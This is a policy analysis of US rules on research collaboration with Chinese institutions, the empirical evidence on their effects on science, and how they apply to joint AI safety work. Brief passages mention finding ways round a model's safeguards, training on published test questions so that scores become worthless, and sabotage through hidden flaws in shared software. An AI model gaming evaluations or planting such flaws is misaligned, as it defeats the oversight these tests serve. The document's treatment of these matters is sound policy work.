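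华侨网's *损人不利己！美国NSF推新规，“几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting in *Science*, cites Kevin Wozniak of COGR, an association of research universities. He said that co-authorship is not necessarily collaboration, but that NIH treats it as one factor in deciding whether a grant-holder has broken the rules. NSF has not yet explained whether it would count as collaboration if, for example, two scientists each did a separate part of a study and combined the results at the end.

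#### How many lists apply

Both RPI and Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* count twelve lists in NSF's letter. Ohio State adds that the policy aligns with the Defense Department's approach, although the Defense Department names thirteen lists. UCSF notes that NSF's lists include at least one from Customs and Border Protection, which does not appear in the Defense Department's matrix. A university that screens its partners against only one of the two sets could therefore miss a name that appears only in the other.

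Who controls the lists matters more than how many institutions are on them. The Pentagon added Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan to the Section 1286 list fifteen days after NSF published its letter, which extended the planned ban to two of China's leading universities without any further decision by NSF. Denis Simon, a former executive vice-chancellor of Duke Kunshan University, told *Science* that the policy would let Moolenaar get anyone he liked onto the prohibited lists. That overstates a congressman's power, since officials decide on listings, but Moolenaar did ask the Pentagon in October to add more institutions and talent programmes to the Section 1286 list.

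#### Objections and present status

Chinese critics argue that NSF is misusing the lists. 胡 (2026), in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in China's official *Science and Technology Daily*, points out that neither the Entity List nor the 1260H list prohibits joint research. However, a funder can still refuse to pay for legal research. The stronger objection is that officials put many organisations on these lists for reasons unrelated to research. For example, a textile company's record on forced labour does not show how risky a joint chemistry project would be.

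Moolenaar called the policy "commendable and commonsense", Quaggin reports, and urged all federal agencies to copy it. Supporters could also point out that scientists can check a list before starting a proposal.

NSF planned to impose the ban during the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026, through its new guide for grant-holders. It then received thousands of comments on the draft guide. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* on 4 December that NSF had dropped some of its most controversial grantmaking proposals but still faced calls to revise its research-security policies.

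### Section 200.220 of the White House grants rule

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has proposed a government-wide ban that would not depend on whether a Chinese university appears on a list. On 29 May 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies published a draft revision of the federal grant rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Most of the draft concerns other subjects, such as the power of political appointees to review grants, but Section 200.220 concerns foreign partners.

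Under that section, nobody could use federal funds to support a collaboration, agreement, programme or activity with a "covered foreign country" or "covered foreign entity". Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Saudi Arabia among the covered countries, and says the rule would also cover entities they own or control. These would appear to include all of China's public universities.

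According to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed rule would fundamentally impact federal grant and financial assistance framework* (2026), the draft national security rule covers foreign adversaries and any "country of particular concern," the State Department's label for governments that severely violate religious freedom. Saudi Arabia has long had that label, so the rule would cover it too.

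OMB presents section 200.220 as a uniform version of the Wolf Amendment, which applies to bilateral work and only a few agencies. But the section would go further by covering multilateral work and every federal grant programme. An American group in a twelve-country climate project could not use its grant for the collaboration if a Chinese state institute were also a member, unless the group obtained an exception.

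The exceptions are narrow. A statute may expressly authorise the work, or the head of an agency or a deputy may find that it both poses no risk to national security and serves the national interest. Any research would struggle to meet the no-risk standard. Scientists could still use non-federal money, but the ban would also cover travel and indirect costs, the share of a grant that pays for buildings and administration. A university might therefore need separate accounts for a privately funded project in a laboratory that federal grants help to maintain.

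The two bans would treat work with the chemist Omar Yaghi differently. According to 华侨网, Tsinghua University recently recruited him from Berkeley after he shared the 2025 Nobel prize. An NSF-funded chemist could work with him under letter 26-022, because Tsinghua as a whole is not on the lists that NSF uses. Under section 200.220, she could not use federal money for that work, because he works for a Chinese state university.

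Congress has temporarily blocked OMB's proposed grants rule. Section 157 of the temporary spending act that President Trump signed on 2 September 2026 bars OMB from issuing or finalising the rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December, according to BDO's *More Than a Funding Extension*. *Science* had earlier reported the proposal alongside the NSF ban, but the freeze covers OMB's rule and does not mention NSF's letter.

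The effect on individual agencies is less clear. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal by an association of biologists, reports that NSF removed from its draft guide the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal. In November, other agencies were still trying to write parts of the rule into their own policies. None of the funding bills then proposed would extend the freeze, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. If Congress does not extend the freeze by 11 December, OMB may finalise the rule.

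### The SIRA and SAFE Research bills

Moolenaar wants Congress to write the list-based ban into law. Senator Jim Banks introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act (SIRA Act) on 14 May 2026, and Moolenaar introduced a House bill of the same name five days later (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Both bills went to committee.

Banks's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would bar anyone from using a federal research award to collaborate with a listed organisation or "an individual associated with" one. Unlike NSF, the bill defines collaboration. The definition includes co-authorship, sharing data or software, joint laboratories, visiting posts and joint supervision of students, and each funding agency could add to it. The bill does not define "associated", so it is unclear whether a part-time lecturer at Beihang or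 a recent graduate would count.

The bill names more than a dozen lists, including a new list of biotechnology companies. It also covers any other list that the President or one of three cabinet secretaries uses to restrict dealings for reasons of national security, foreign policy or human rights. An agency could waive the ban if national security required it, or if the work were essential to a clearly defined scientific or public-health purpose and could not reasonably be done otherwise. The agency would have to tell Congress within 30 days. This waiver is more useful to researchers than the Defense Department's because it can be granted on scientific grounds.

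The SAFE Research Act, which Moolenaar proposed in 2025, is much harsher because it would exclude the scientist as well as the project. A researcher could lose federal science funding for collaborating with anyone affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity", a category that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Collaboration would include co-authorship and advising a foreign graduate student. Ties from the previous five years would count, so a paper that was acceptable in 2024 could make its American author ineligible in 2027.

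The physicist Peter Michelson organised a protest against Moolenaar's earlier legislation, which hundreds of Stanford academics signed. The House included the SAFE text in its version of the 2026 defence policy act, but negotiators left it out of the final law. The SAFE and SIRA bills will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

The following table applies each measure to three cases, using the lists as they stood after July 2026.

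| Measure | New joint project with Tsinghua | New joint project with Shanghai Jiao Tong | Old paper with a Shanghai Jiao Tong professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment (NASA) | Barred if bilateral | Barred if bilateral | No effect |
| Defense Department matrix | Possible after review | Barred | Mitigation for five years |
| NSF letter 26-022 | Allowed | Barred | No effect announced |
| Section 200.220, frozen | Barred | Barred | No effect |
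| SIRA bill | Allowed | Barred | No effect |
| SAFE Research bill | Applicant loses eligibility | Applicant loses eligibility | Applicant may lose eligibility for five years |

### Rules that also consider the subject

All these bans depend on who the partner is and, apart from their waivers, apply whatever the research topic. Canada considers both the partner and the topic. Under its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, in force since May 2024, the federal granting councils refuse a project only if it meets two conditions. The project must aim to advance a technology on a published list of sensitive areas, which includes AI and quantum science. A researcher on the project must also currently hold a post at, or receive support from, an organisation on a second list. That list began with about a hundred names, most of them Chinese universities and institutes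 with military or state-security links.

A Canadian astronomer can therefore keep a partner at Beihang, but a quantum engineer cannot. The policy is about as predictable as NSF's ban, because an applicant can check both lists in advance, and it spares fields in which a ban would achieve little. But officials have to decide which technologies are sensitive, and an applicant may describe a project so that it falls just outside the listed areas.

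The Netherlands leaves more to its universities. Since 2022 the government has run a contact point for "knowledge security", where a university can ask several ministries and the intelligence services about a proposed partner. The advice is confidential and not binding, and no list automatically rules out a Chinese institution. Advisers can consider details that a list misses, such as which laboratory a visitor will enter. But the system depends on universities asking for advice and being willing to give up a partner who brings money. The Dutch government evidently thought advice was not enough, because in 2025 it consulted on a law to screen individual researchers before they can access the most sensitive technology.

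*Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) proposes the most detailed alternative in the United States. It would sort fields of science by the kind of harm that could result, how likely it is and how serious it would be. A field is green, and open to everyone, if all three risks are low. It is yellow if one risk is elevated, and red if two are high or a single consequence would be catastrophic. The draft classifies ecology, pure mathematics and fundamental chemistry as green. Professional societies would set the categories with government officials as observers. An outside body would keep a register of yellow projects, and the register could not be used for enforcement.

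The draft is less permissive towards China than its title suggests. Wagner and Simon's main innovation is a middle category, yellow, which they define at one point as collaboration with allies only. That definition would exclude Chinese partners. Elsewhere they recommend case-by-case scrutiny for many yellow fields, and would let researchers petition to work with China where it leads the world. They place AI and machine learning in red until experts divide up the field, and suggest that theoretical machine learning could end up green or yellow.

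Their plan would move the decision from officials who maintain lists for other purposes to people who understand the science, but those people would be judging work that they and their colleagues want to do. Congress is unlikely to accept that while its China committee counts joint papers as security failures, and the proposal to keep the government as an observer makes agreement harder. Canada's system avoids the problem because officials set both lists, but scientists outside the sensitive fields do not need their permission.

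## What the measures did to science

After 2019, joint work by American and Chinese scientists made up a smaller share of world science. American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues lost citations and federal funding compared with similar scientists who had worked with colleagues from other countries. US policy probably caused part of both changes, but no study can isolate the effect of any one measure. Nobody has counted how many thefts or military uses the measures prevented. The data end before the funding bans of 2026, so they mostly reflect the China Initiative, the NIH inquiries and the political climate of those years.

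### Joint papers

*Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) counted papers from 2016 to 2021 in Web of Science, a large index of scientific journals. Papers with authors in both the United States and China fell from 2.71% of the world's output in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021. Over the whole period, the share of China's papers with an American co-author fell from 12% to 8%. China's joint work with Europe kept growing, though more slowly in 2021.

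The European figures help separate the effects of politics from those of the pandemic, which also stopped travel between China and Europe. If the pandemic alone had ended joint projects, Chinese work with Europeans should have fallen too. Wagner and Cai also argue that the decline in Chinese work with the United States began in 2019, before the pandemic. That argument is weaker, because by their own count joint US-Chinese papers peaked as a share of world papers in 2019, and in most fields the sharp drop came in 2020.

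Later figures show the same contrast between China and other partners. Simon and Wagner found that joint US-China papers fell by nearly 20% between 2017 and 2024, while US-EU papers grew by 21% and US-India papers nearly doubled.

China was also changing. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) adjusts for how much each country publishes and dates the weakening of US-China ties from 2015, three years before the China Initiative. A Quincy Institute brief notes that China's five-year plan for 2016–2020 had a separate programme for international scientific cooperation and that the next two plans had none, though it warns against reading too much into the omission.

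Scientists in China also have many more potential collaborators at home. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, reports that China's annual output grew from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, and that the share written without foreign partners rose from 77% to about 82%. That growth lowers the share of papers with foreign partners, but does not by itself explain why the number of US-China papers fell.

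Wagner also found that the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell least in fields with military uses. Between 2018 and 2022 it dropped by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and by 17.3 in psychology. She concludes that governments did not suppress collaboration in sensitive fields. However, her figures combine partners from all countries, so they would not change if a Chinese engineer replaced an American co-author with a German one. Simon and Wagner counted only US-China papers, which makes their study the better guide to the effect of American rules. They found some of the largest declines in sensitive areas of engineering.

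### How a comparison group works

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) followed American life scientists before and after NIH began its inquiries in 2018 to show what happened to individuals, which counts of papers cannot do. It compared 35,140 senior scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published with other foreigners but not with anyone in China.

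The following table gives the average number of citations to the papers a scientist published in one year.

| Group | Papers from 2015–2018 | Papers from 2019–2021 | Later figure as a share of the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists with Chinese co-authors | 383.8 | 147.4 | 38.4% |
| Scientists with other foreign co-authors | 114.0 | 47.9 | 42.0% |

Citations fell steeply in both groups, mainly because other scientists had had less time to cite the newer papers. The inquiries therefore don't account for the whole fall of more than 60% in the first row. The second row shows roughly how large a fall to expect without the inquiries.

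If the scientists with Chinese co-authors had also kept 42.0% of their earlier figure, they would have had about 161 citations. They had 147, about 9% fewer, and that shortfall is the estimated effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it compares the change in one group with the change in another.

Jia and colleagues then adjusted for earlier productivity, NIH support and Asian descent because the groups differed in all three. After these adjustments, citations fell by about 10%. The number of papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, fell by only about 2%.

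The method assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate if NIH had not begun its inquiries. Several findings support this assumption. The groups did not diverge before 2018, and a gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. The gap was also wider in fields that depended more on NIH money or on work with China.

The pandemic still complicates the comparison, because two of the three later years were 2020 and 2021. China's long border closure may have hurt Americans who relied on a laboratory in Shanghai more than those who relied on one in Munich. Excluding papers about COVID-19 did not change the result, but it does not correct for this difference.

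Jia and colleagues also could not tell whether the citations fell because the papers had become worse or because other scientists had become less willing to cite them. Chinese readers may account for some of the loss. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of references in Chinese papers that went to American work fell by about 4–7% after 2016, relative to the share that went to British work. American scientists with Chinese colleagues probably had more Chinese readers to lose, so the 10% figure may overstate the damage to the research itself.

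The losses extended beyond scientists under investigation. Scientists with Chinese co-authors did no worse at universities where the press had reported inquiries than at other universities. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom were reluctant to start or continue projects with China. Some said they had lost access to equipment, laboratories and students. NIH had suspended funding to two of them for several years, and one had nearly closed their laboratory.

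### Federal grants and changes of topic

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied grants across science and engineering in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*. They matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties received 17.5% less federal funding a year than expected from the comparison group. Their funding from all sources fell by an estimated 10.8%, though that result was of borderline statistical significance.

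Scientists with Chinese ties were also more likely to stop publishing. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still active, compared with 95% of the other scientists, though the two groups had stopped at similar rates before 2019. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56% of the group with Chinese ties but 64% of those in it who stopped publishing.

Li and colleagues measured the money scientists received, so they cannot tell whether agencies rejected more applications or scientists submitted fewer. The agencies' reviews are at fault if they led to good proposals being turned down because of old Chinese ties. But if scientists were too afraid to apply, fairer reviews would help only once scientists trusted them.

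Many scientists moved to new topics. Those who kept their old topics lost a significant amount of federal funding relative to the comparison group, but those who switched did not. This does not prove that switching protected anyone's grants, because scientists with good prospects may find it easier to switch. There was also no sign that switching protected scientists of Asian descent, younger scientists or those in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology.

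Some scientists may have changed only how they described their work. Wagner compared the titles and abstracts of computer science papers from before and after 2018. Security-related words became rarer in papers with Chinese authors, although they became more common in the field as a whole. Her results are preliminary and cannot show whether researchers changed their topics or only their wording. If they are changing only the wording, reviewers will find it harder to judge a project's risks from its abstract.

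### Researchers in China

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by 6% relative to the second, and its papers in the most cited 5% of journals fell by about 9%. Its total number of papers fell only slightly.

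This study accounts for other possible causes better than most. Both groups worked in China, so they experienced the same lockdowns, government policies and growth in domestic science, but one had American partners and the other European. Although Aghion and colleagues name their estimate after the China Initiative, it also includes the effects of visa limits and every other US restriction of the period. They also note that Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect in 2024 with a similar method.

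The Chinese researchers found new co-authors elsewhere as quickly as they lost American ones, but the average quality of their co-authors declined. The most productive researchers and those in fields that Americans dominated lost the most.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that China published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021 and would have published about 72,000 without the restrictions. They estimate that the restrictions reduced its total output by only 4%. The 72,000 figure is probably too high, because they attribute the whole decline in joint papers after 2018 to US policy.

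Flynn and colleagues found no significant fall in the number of papers by China-based scientists whose work had drawn heavily on American research. The two studies are compatible, because scientists who only read American papers can still do so, whereas those who lose an American co-author lose that colleague's skill and contacts.

### Fear among scientists of Chinese origin

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid of conducting research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

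The 445 respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants had reasons that reflect the prosecutions over paperwork. Among them, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66% feared that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion.

These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. Xie and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the China Initiative, and had no complete list of scientists to sample at random. They warn that the results would tend to exaggerate the harm, both because of who chose to respond and because respondents may have given the answers they felt they ought to give.

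The survey also had no earlier round for comparison, and it took place when hostility towards Asian Americans was high. Among respondents who felt unsafe, 67% blamed government investigations and 65% blamed anti-Asian violence. Fear was clearly common, but the survey cannot show how much of it would have existed without the China Initiative.

An earlier survey by Lee and Li, from 2021, is more useful on this point because it also included scientists who were not of Chinese ethnicity. Flynn and colleagues report that 50.7% of scientists of Chinese ethnicity felt considerable fear of US government surveillance, compared with 11.7% of the others. In the same survey, according to Aghion and colleagues, 16% of scientists who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration unexpectedly. Of these, 61% said they wanted to keep their distance from Chinese collaborators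 because of the China Initiative, which was the most common reason.

NIH has since acknowledged part of the problem. The editorial *Pandora's Box* quotes Monica Bertagnolli, then the NIH director, as saying that government actions had had the "unintended consequences of creating a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

### Students and departures

Some of the loss came from students who did not come to the United States. Flynn and colleagues used CVs posted on ORCID, an online register of researchers, and inferred ethnicity from names. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, compared with other students. Those who did come became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. More of both groups went to other English-speaking countries.

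The pandemic cannot explain these changes, because the period ends in 2019. Better universities in China cannot fully explain them either, since they would not lead students to choose Britain or Australia. Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern among ethnically Chinese students from outside China, which suggests that Chinese policy and US visa limits on Chinese citizens were not the only causes. They attribute much of the change to anti-Chinese feeling in the United States.

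Their results also make it harder to blame the China Initiative alone, because the effects began before the Justice Department launched it. Over the longer period, the output of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States fell by 2–6% compared with their colleagues' output. The rate at which they stopped publishing rose by 7%.

The data on scientists returning to China are less conclusive. Xie and colleagues traced changes of address in more than 2.3 million papers. By 2018, four to five times as many junior scientists of Chinese origin were returning each year as in 2005–2010, and three to four times as many experienced ones. By 2021 the figure was five to six times the earlier level, except in the life sciences.

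Returns to China had been rising for years before the China Initiative, as Chinese universities offered more money and better laboratories. They rose faster after 2018, but Xie and colleagues did not compare this increase with returns to other countries. Jia and colleagues used a comparison group and found some evidence that American life scientists with Chinese co-authors became more likely to leave. The number who left was too small to account for the loss of citations.

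Most Chinese scientists have stayed in the United States. Xie and colleagues report that about 87% of Chinese citizens who earn American doctorates in science and engineering remain in the country to work, and that few scientists return to China relative to the number of Chinese-American scientists. Applications to NSF from Asian American scientists fell by 28% between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17% for all scientists, but most of that period came before the measures.

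### Men and women

The effects may also differ by sex, though few studies have tested this. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (Cook, 2026) used citations as a rough measure of merit to compare Chinese and non-Chinese professors who held posts of similar prestige in the top 100 US departments in sociology, economics, chemistry and physics.

Chinese men had more citations than non-Chinese men in comparable posts, which suggests that departments expected more of them, while Chinese women had fewer than their non-Chinese counterparts. Cook interprets these differences as a penalty for Chinese men and a bonus for Chinese women.

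The finding concerns bias in academic hiring and does not show an effect of research-security rules. Many of these professors got their jobs long before 2018, and Cook does not compare hiring before and after that year. Citations depend on a scientist's speciality and network as well as the quality of the work. Still, the result is a reason to avoid treating Chinese scientists as a single group, as most of the other studies do.

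### Listed universities and AI

Little research covers universities on the Entity List. Lu and Xiao (2025), in *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, collected more than 360,000 papers from seven Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry, including Beihang and Harbin Institute of Technology. The number of papers these universities wrote with Americans grew from 2007 to 2019 and then declined, while their work with other Chinese and foreign partners kept growing.

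Lu and Xiao connect the decline to the Entity List but say they did not measure causation. The dates do not fit their explanation well. Beihang had been on the list since 2001, but the group's joint work with Americans still grew for more than a decade. They also say Harbin Institute of Technology was listed in 2019, but the Commerce Department listed it in 2020. The China Initiative and the growing caution of American universities could have produced the same decline. A better study would compare listed universities with similar unlisted ones, using the date each listed university was added.

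Studies of companies also disagree. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* finds that listed Chinese firms applied for more patents and spent more on research, perhaps because they had to replace American technology. Other studies using patent data have found the opposite.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the share of machine-learning papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, and links the fall to reduced collaboration between China and the United States. It also cites Stanford's *AI Index*, which counted about four times as many US-China AI papers in 2021 as in 2010. The count was still rising in 2021, during the pandemic, but by only 2.1%. Neither set of figures has a comparison group that could distinguish the effects of US policy from those of the growth of China's own AI laboratories,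 and neither covers AI safety research separately.

### What anyone knows about the benefits

The clearest measured benefit is the discovery of undisclosed ties. The serious violations NIH found show that some scientists concealed ties, but not how common this was or whether it has declined. NIH now opens fewer cases, which could mean that scientists disclose more, that they have fewer Chinese ties, or that NIH is looking less hard for violations.

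No one has published an estimate of thefts prevented. In *The China Initiative must end* (2022), Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued that the initiative had produced very little evidence, if any, that trade secrets had reached China early. He was arguing against the programme, and his claim fits the academic prosecutions better than the industrial ones, which included proven attempts at theft. The lack of proven theft at universities does not rule it out, because successful spies leave little evidence. Scientists who turn down a suspicious offer do not appear in court records either.

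There is also no public measure of how much military use the restrictions have prevented. The House Select Committee counted papers with defence-linked partners, and a Defense Department official said his department had documented diverted research money. Neither has shown that a restriction kept the Chinese military from gaining a capability.

The Strategist treats the decline in joint work on critical technologies as a sign that the policies "are having an effect". That is true if the aim was to reduce the number of joint papers, but showing a gain in security would require evidence that the lost projects were dangerous and that China did not obtain the same knowledge from journals or other partners.

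The argument that slowing Chinese science itself benefits the United States is harder to dismiss. Aghion and colleagues think that each affected researcher lost about as much in China as in the United States, but that more researchers were affected in China. In 2018 about 146,000 researchers in China worked with Americans, while 99,000 Americans worked with researchers in China. Someone who sees the two countries as rivals in everything could accept those losses.

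But the losses extended to medicine and other fields with little military value. Jia and colleagues found that the fields with the largest estimated harm also grew more slowly in both countries. Making Chinese cancer research less productive serves none of the purposes in the White House's definition of research security.

Officials know they lack evidence. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), a speaker named Caputo said that no routinely collected data measure whether research-security efforts succeed. Caputo added that NSF has useful information on grant proposals, but that the Defense Department cannot see it.

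Some of this would not be hard to measure. Each year an agency could check a random sample of its grant-holders for undisclosed foreign ties. If the share with such ties fell, that would be evidence that the disclosure rules were working. Theft and military use would be harder to measure, but independent reviewers with security clearances could judge from past cases what China had gained and whether the present rules would have stopped it.

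## What the rules mean for joint AI safety research

US law has no separate category for AI safety research, the technical work of testing, understanding and controlling AI systems to prevent serious harm. A study of whether a model could help someone build a weapon comes under the same rules as a study of how to make the model faster. An American who wants to do such work with a Chinese partner has to consider which lists the partner is on, who is paying, and whether they intend to publish.

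*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that researchers in the United States and China already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. In 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and it has stayed ahead since.

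Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign author. The count also includes a paper with Chinese and British co-authors under both countries, so it is a better guide to China's rank than to the number of joint projects. Bucknall and colleagues left out their incomplete data for 2023 and 2024, and the *AI Index* figures given earlier for AI as a whole stop at 2021, so neither covers the period when the US government listed several of China's main AI institutions.

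### Chinese bodies that do safety work

The United States and Britain set up government AI safety institutes in late 2023. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, names five government-linked Chinese bodies as the most promising counterparts. Only one of the five is known to be on a US restricted-party list.

| Body | Safety work | US lists |
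|---|---|---|
| CAICT, a think tank inside China's industry ministry | Tests models for bias, violent content and, apparently, "appeals for rights" by the AI | No listing known |
| Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute | Runs the OpenCompass testing platform and built a safety test that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons | No listing known |
| TC260, a committee of the national standards body | Wrote a voluntary risk framework that includes loss of human control over AI | No listing known |
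| Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University | Studies AI policy and organises international forums | No listing known for the institute |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Does some technical safety work and promotes international cooperation on safety | Entity List since March 2025 |

In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA, a network that serves as China's official counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its members include Tsinghua, CAICT, BAAI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Yaqi Li's China Focus prize essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). An American university has to check each member that would take part, because it can't clear the network as a single partner. The academy has the ambiguous Section 1286 entry described earlier.

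Taking part in safety efforts has not kept Chinese organisations off the lists. The AI company Zhipu signed developers' safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Eight months later, the Commerce Department put it and several affiliates on the Entity List, according to the Federal Register (2025). BAAI protested against its own listing, saying that its research was public and that it took part in international dialogues on AI safety, as Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*. Neither point rebuts the charge that it developed models for defence purposes, although its public research affects what Americans may share with it.

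### An interpretability paper with Shanghai Jiao Tong

Suppose an American professor has an NSF grant to study interpretability, or what happens inside a neural network. She wants to write a paper with a researcher employed by Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They will study an open model, whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download.

Under the rules as of 5 December 2026, a US scientist may do joint AI safety research with a scientist at a Shanghai university that is on the Section 1286 list but has no known entry on the Entity List. The Section 1286 list restricts Defense Department funding. Because the two scientists intend to publish, they can exchange drafts, code and early results without an export licence. The US scientist must report any support she receives from Shanghai.

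In its July letter, NSF told researchers that measures to reduce the risk were no longer sufficient for projects with listed organisations. It published a revised draft of its guide for grant-holders on 28 October and took comments until 27 November. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biological societies, welcomed the draft for tying the ban to specific government lists and for keeping a protection for conferences and exchanges in which scientists share information openly and reciprocally. McKenzie reports that other research groups still want changes and warn that the restrictions could discourage partnerships that benefit the United States.

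Once the ban takes effect, the professor cannot write this paper as part of her NSF project. If she does, she breaks the terms of her grant and may have made a false certification, but writing with a colleague in Shanghai is not in itself an offence.

A researcher with an NSF award could still do the joint work with private money, because NSF's ban on collaboration covers only research that the award funds. She would have to keep the work separate from the award. If a doctoral student paid from the award ran the experiments, or the paper acknowledged NSF support, she would struggle to argue that NSF had not funded the work.

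Her co-author's status also matters, because the ban extends to employees of listed organisations. A doctoral student in Shanghai may not be an employee, but working with him in his supervisor's laboratory could still count as collaborating with the university. NSF has not settled the point, and the Defense Department's exclusion of students applies only to its own reviews.

### A test for dangerous capabilities sent to BAAI

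In the second case, a privately funded American non-profit has built a test of whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Such a test consists of tasks, code that runs a model through them and scores the answers, and often techniques for getting the model's best performance. The non-profit wants to give the test to BAAI so that the academy can check its models before releasing them.

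The disclosure duties and funding bans do not apply because no federal money is involved. Export law applies because BAAI is on the Entity List, and how it affects the project depends on whether the non-profit intends to publish the test.

If it does, the test probably qualifies as fundamental research, and the non-profit can send it to BAAI in advance without a licence. The exemption covers private organisations as well as universities, provided they have accepted no secrecy terms. But organisations that build such tests have good reasons to withhold them. A developer could train its model on published questions, which would make the scores worthless, and some of the questions might help a terrorist.

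If the non-profit plans to keep the test private, it needs a licence. The code is software, which export law covers. A list of questions alone is a harder case, because it may not contain information needed to develop, produce or use anything. Detailed material on pathogens or hacking tools could need a licence for any recipient in China, listed or not. The Commerce Department would probably reject an application for BAAI, because it listed the academy for its work on large models and the test measures what those models can do.

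Export law is therefore hardest on the organisation that handles its test most carefully. A wilful violation is also a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, whereas the professor in the first case mainly risks losing her funding.

As a lawful alternative, the non-profit can download a model that BAAI has released openly, run the test itself and publish the scores. It then exports nothing except published results. This does not help with models that BAAI has not yet released, which would be the most useful to test.

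### A joint evaluation of open models

In the third case, an American university and a Chinese group that is not on any US list test several open models for false or harmful answers and publish the results together. The Chinese group might be a Tsinghua laboratory or Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety.

American scientists may work with Tsinghua researchers on a safety study that uses public AI models and will soon be published, and they could still do so under NSF's ban. They must disclose any Chinese support. They should also check each co-author's employers, because a Tsinghua professor with a second post at Shanghai Jiao Tong is an employee of a listed university.

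The choice of models also raises problems. Zhipu is on the Entity List, and Alibaba has been on the 1260H list since June. Downloading a Zhipu model is not an export, because it sends nothing to Zhipu. If the team finds a way round the model's safeguards, it can warn the company freely as long as it intends to publish the finding. If it judges the method too dangerous to publish, a detailed private warning to Zhipu could need a licence. The Defense Department will not fund research that uses a listed organisation's equipment, and it has not explained whether model weights count as equipment.

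The White House's draft grants rule, which Congress has frozen until 11 December, would affect joint AI safety research the most. Work with Tsinghua, a state university, would lose federal funding. A private partner such as Concordia AI might fall outside the ownership test. But according to Granted AI (2026), which publishes advice on grant applications, the draft also bars federal money for "activities in" a covered country, so any part of the project carried out in Beijing could still be ineligible. A separate provision would require senior political appointees to approve in writing any federal research award to a foreign organisation.

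| Case | Rules in force on 5 December 2026 | Once NSF's ban takes effect | If the White House finalises section 200.220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF-funded interpretability paper with Shanghai Jiao Tong | Allowed | Loses NSF funding; allowed with private money | Loses all federal funding; allowed with private money |
| Privately funded, unpublished test sent to BAAI | Needs an export licence and is forbidden without one; allowed if the non-profit intends to publish the test | No change | No change |
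| Joint evaluation of open models with an unlisted group | Allowed | Allowed | Loses federal funding if the partner belongs to the Chinese state or the work takes place in China, unless the agency makes an exception |

### Whether safety research helps a rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways joint safety work could harm a participating country. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other technologies (such as the weak points of a power grid), or give the rival an opening for sabotage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They then assess these four risks in areas where governments or scientists have proposed to cooperate.

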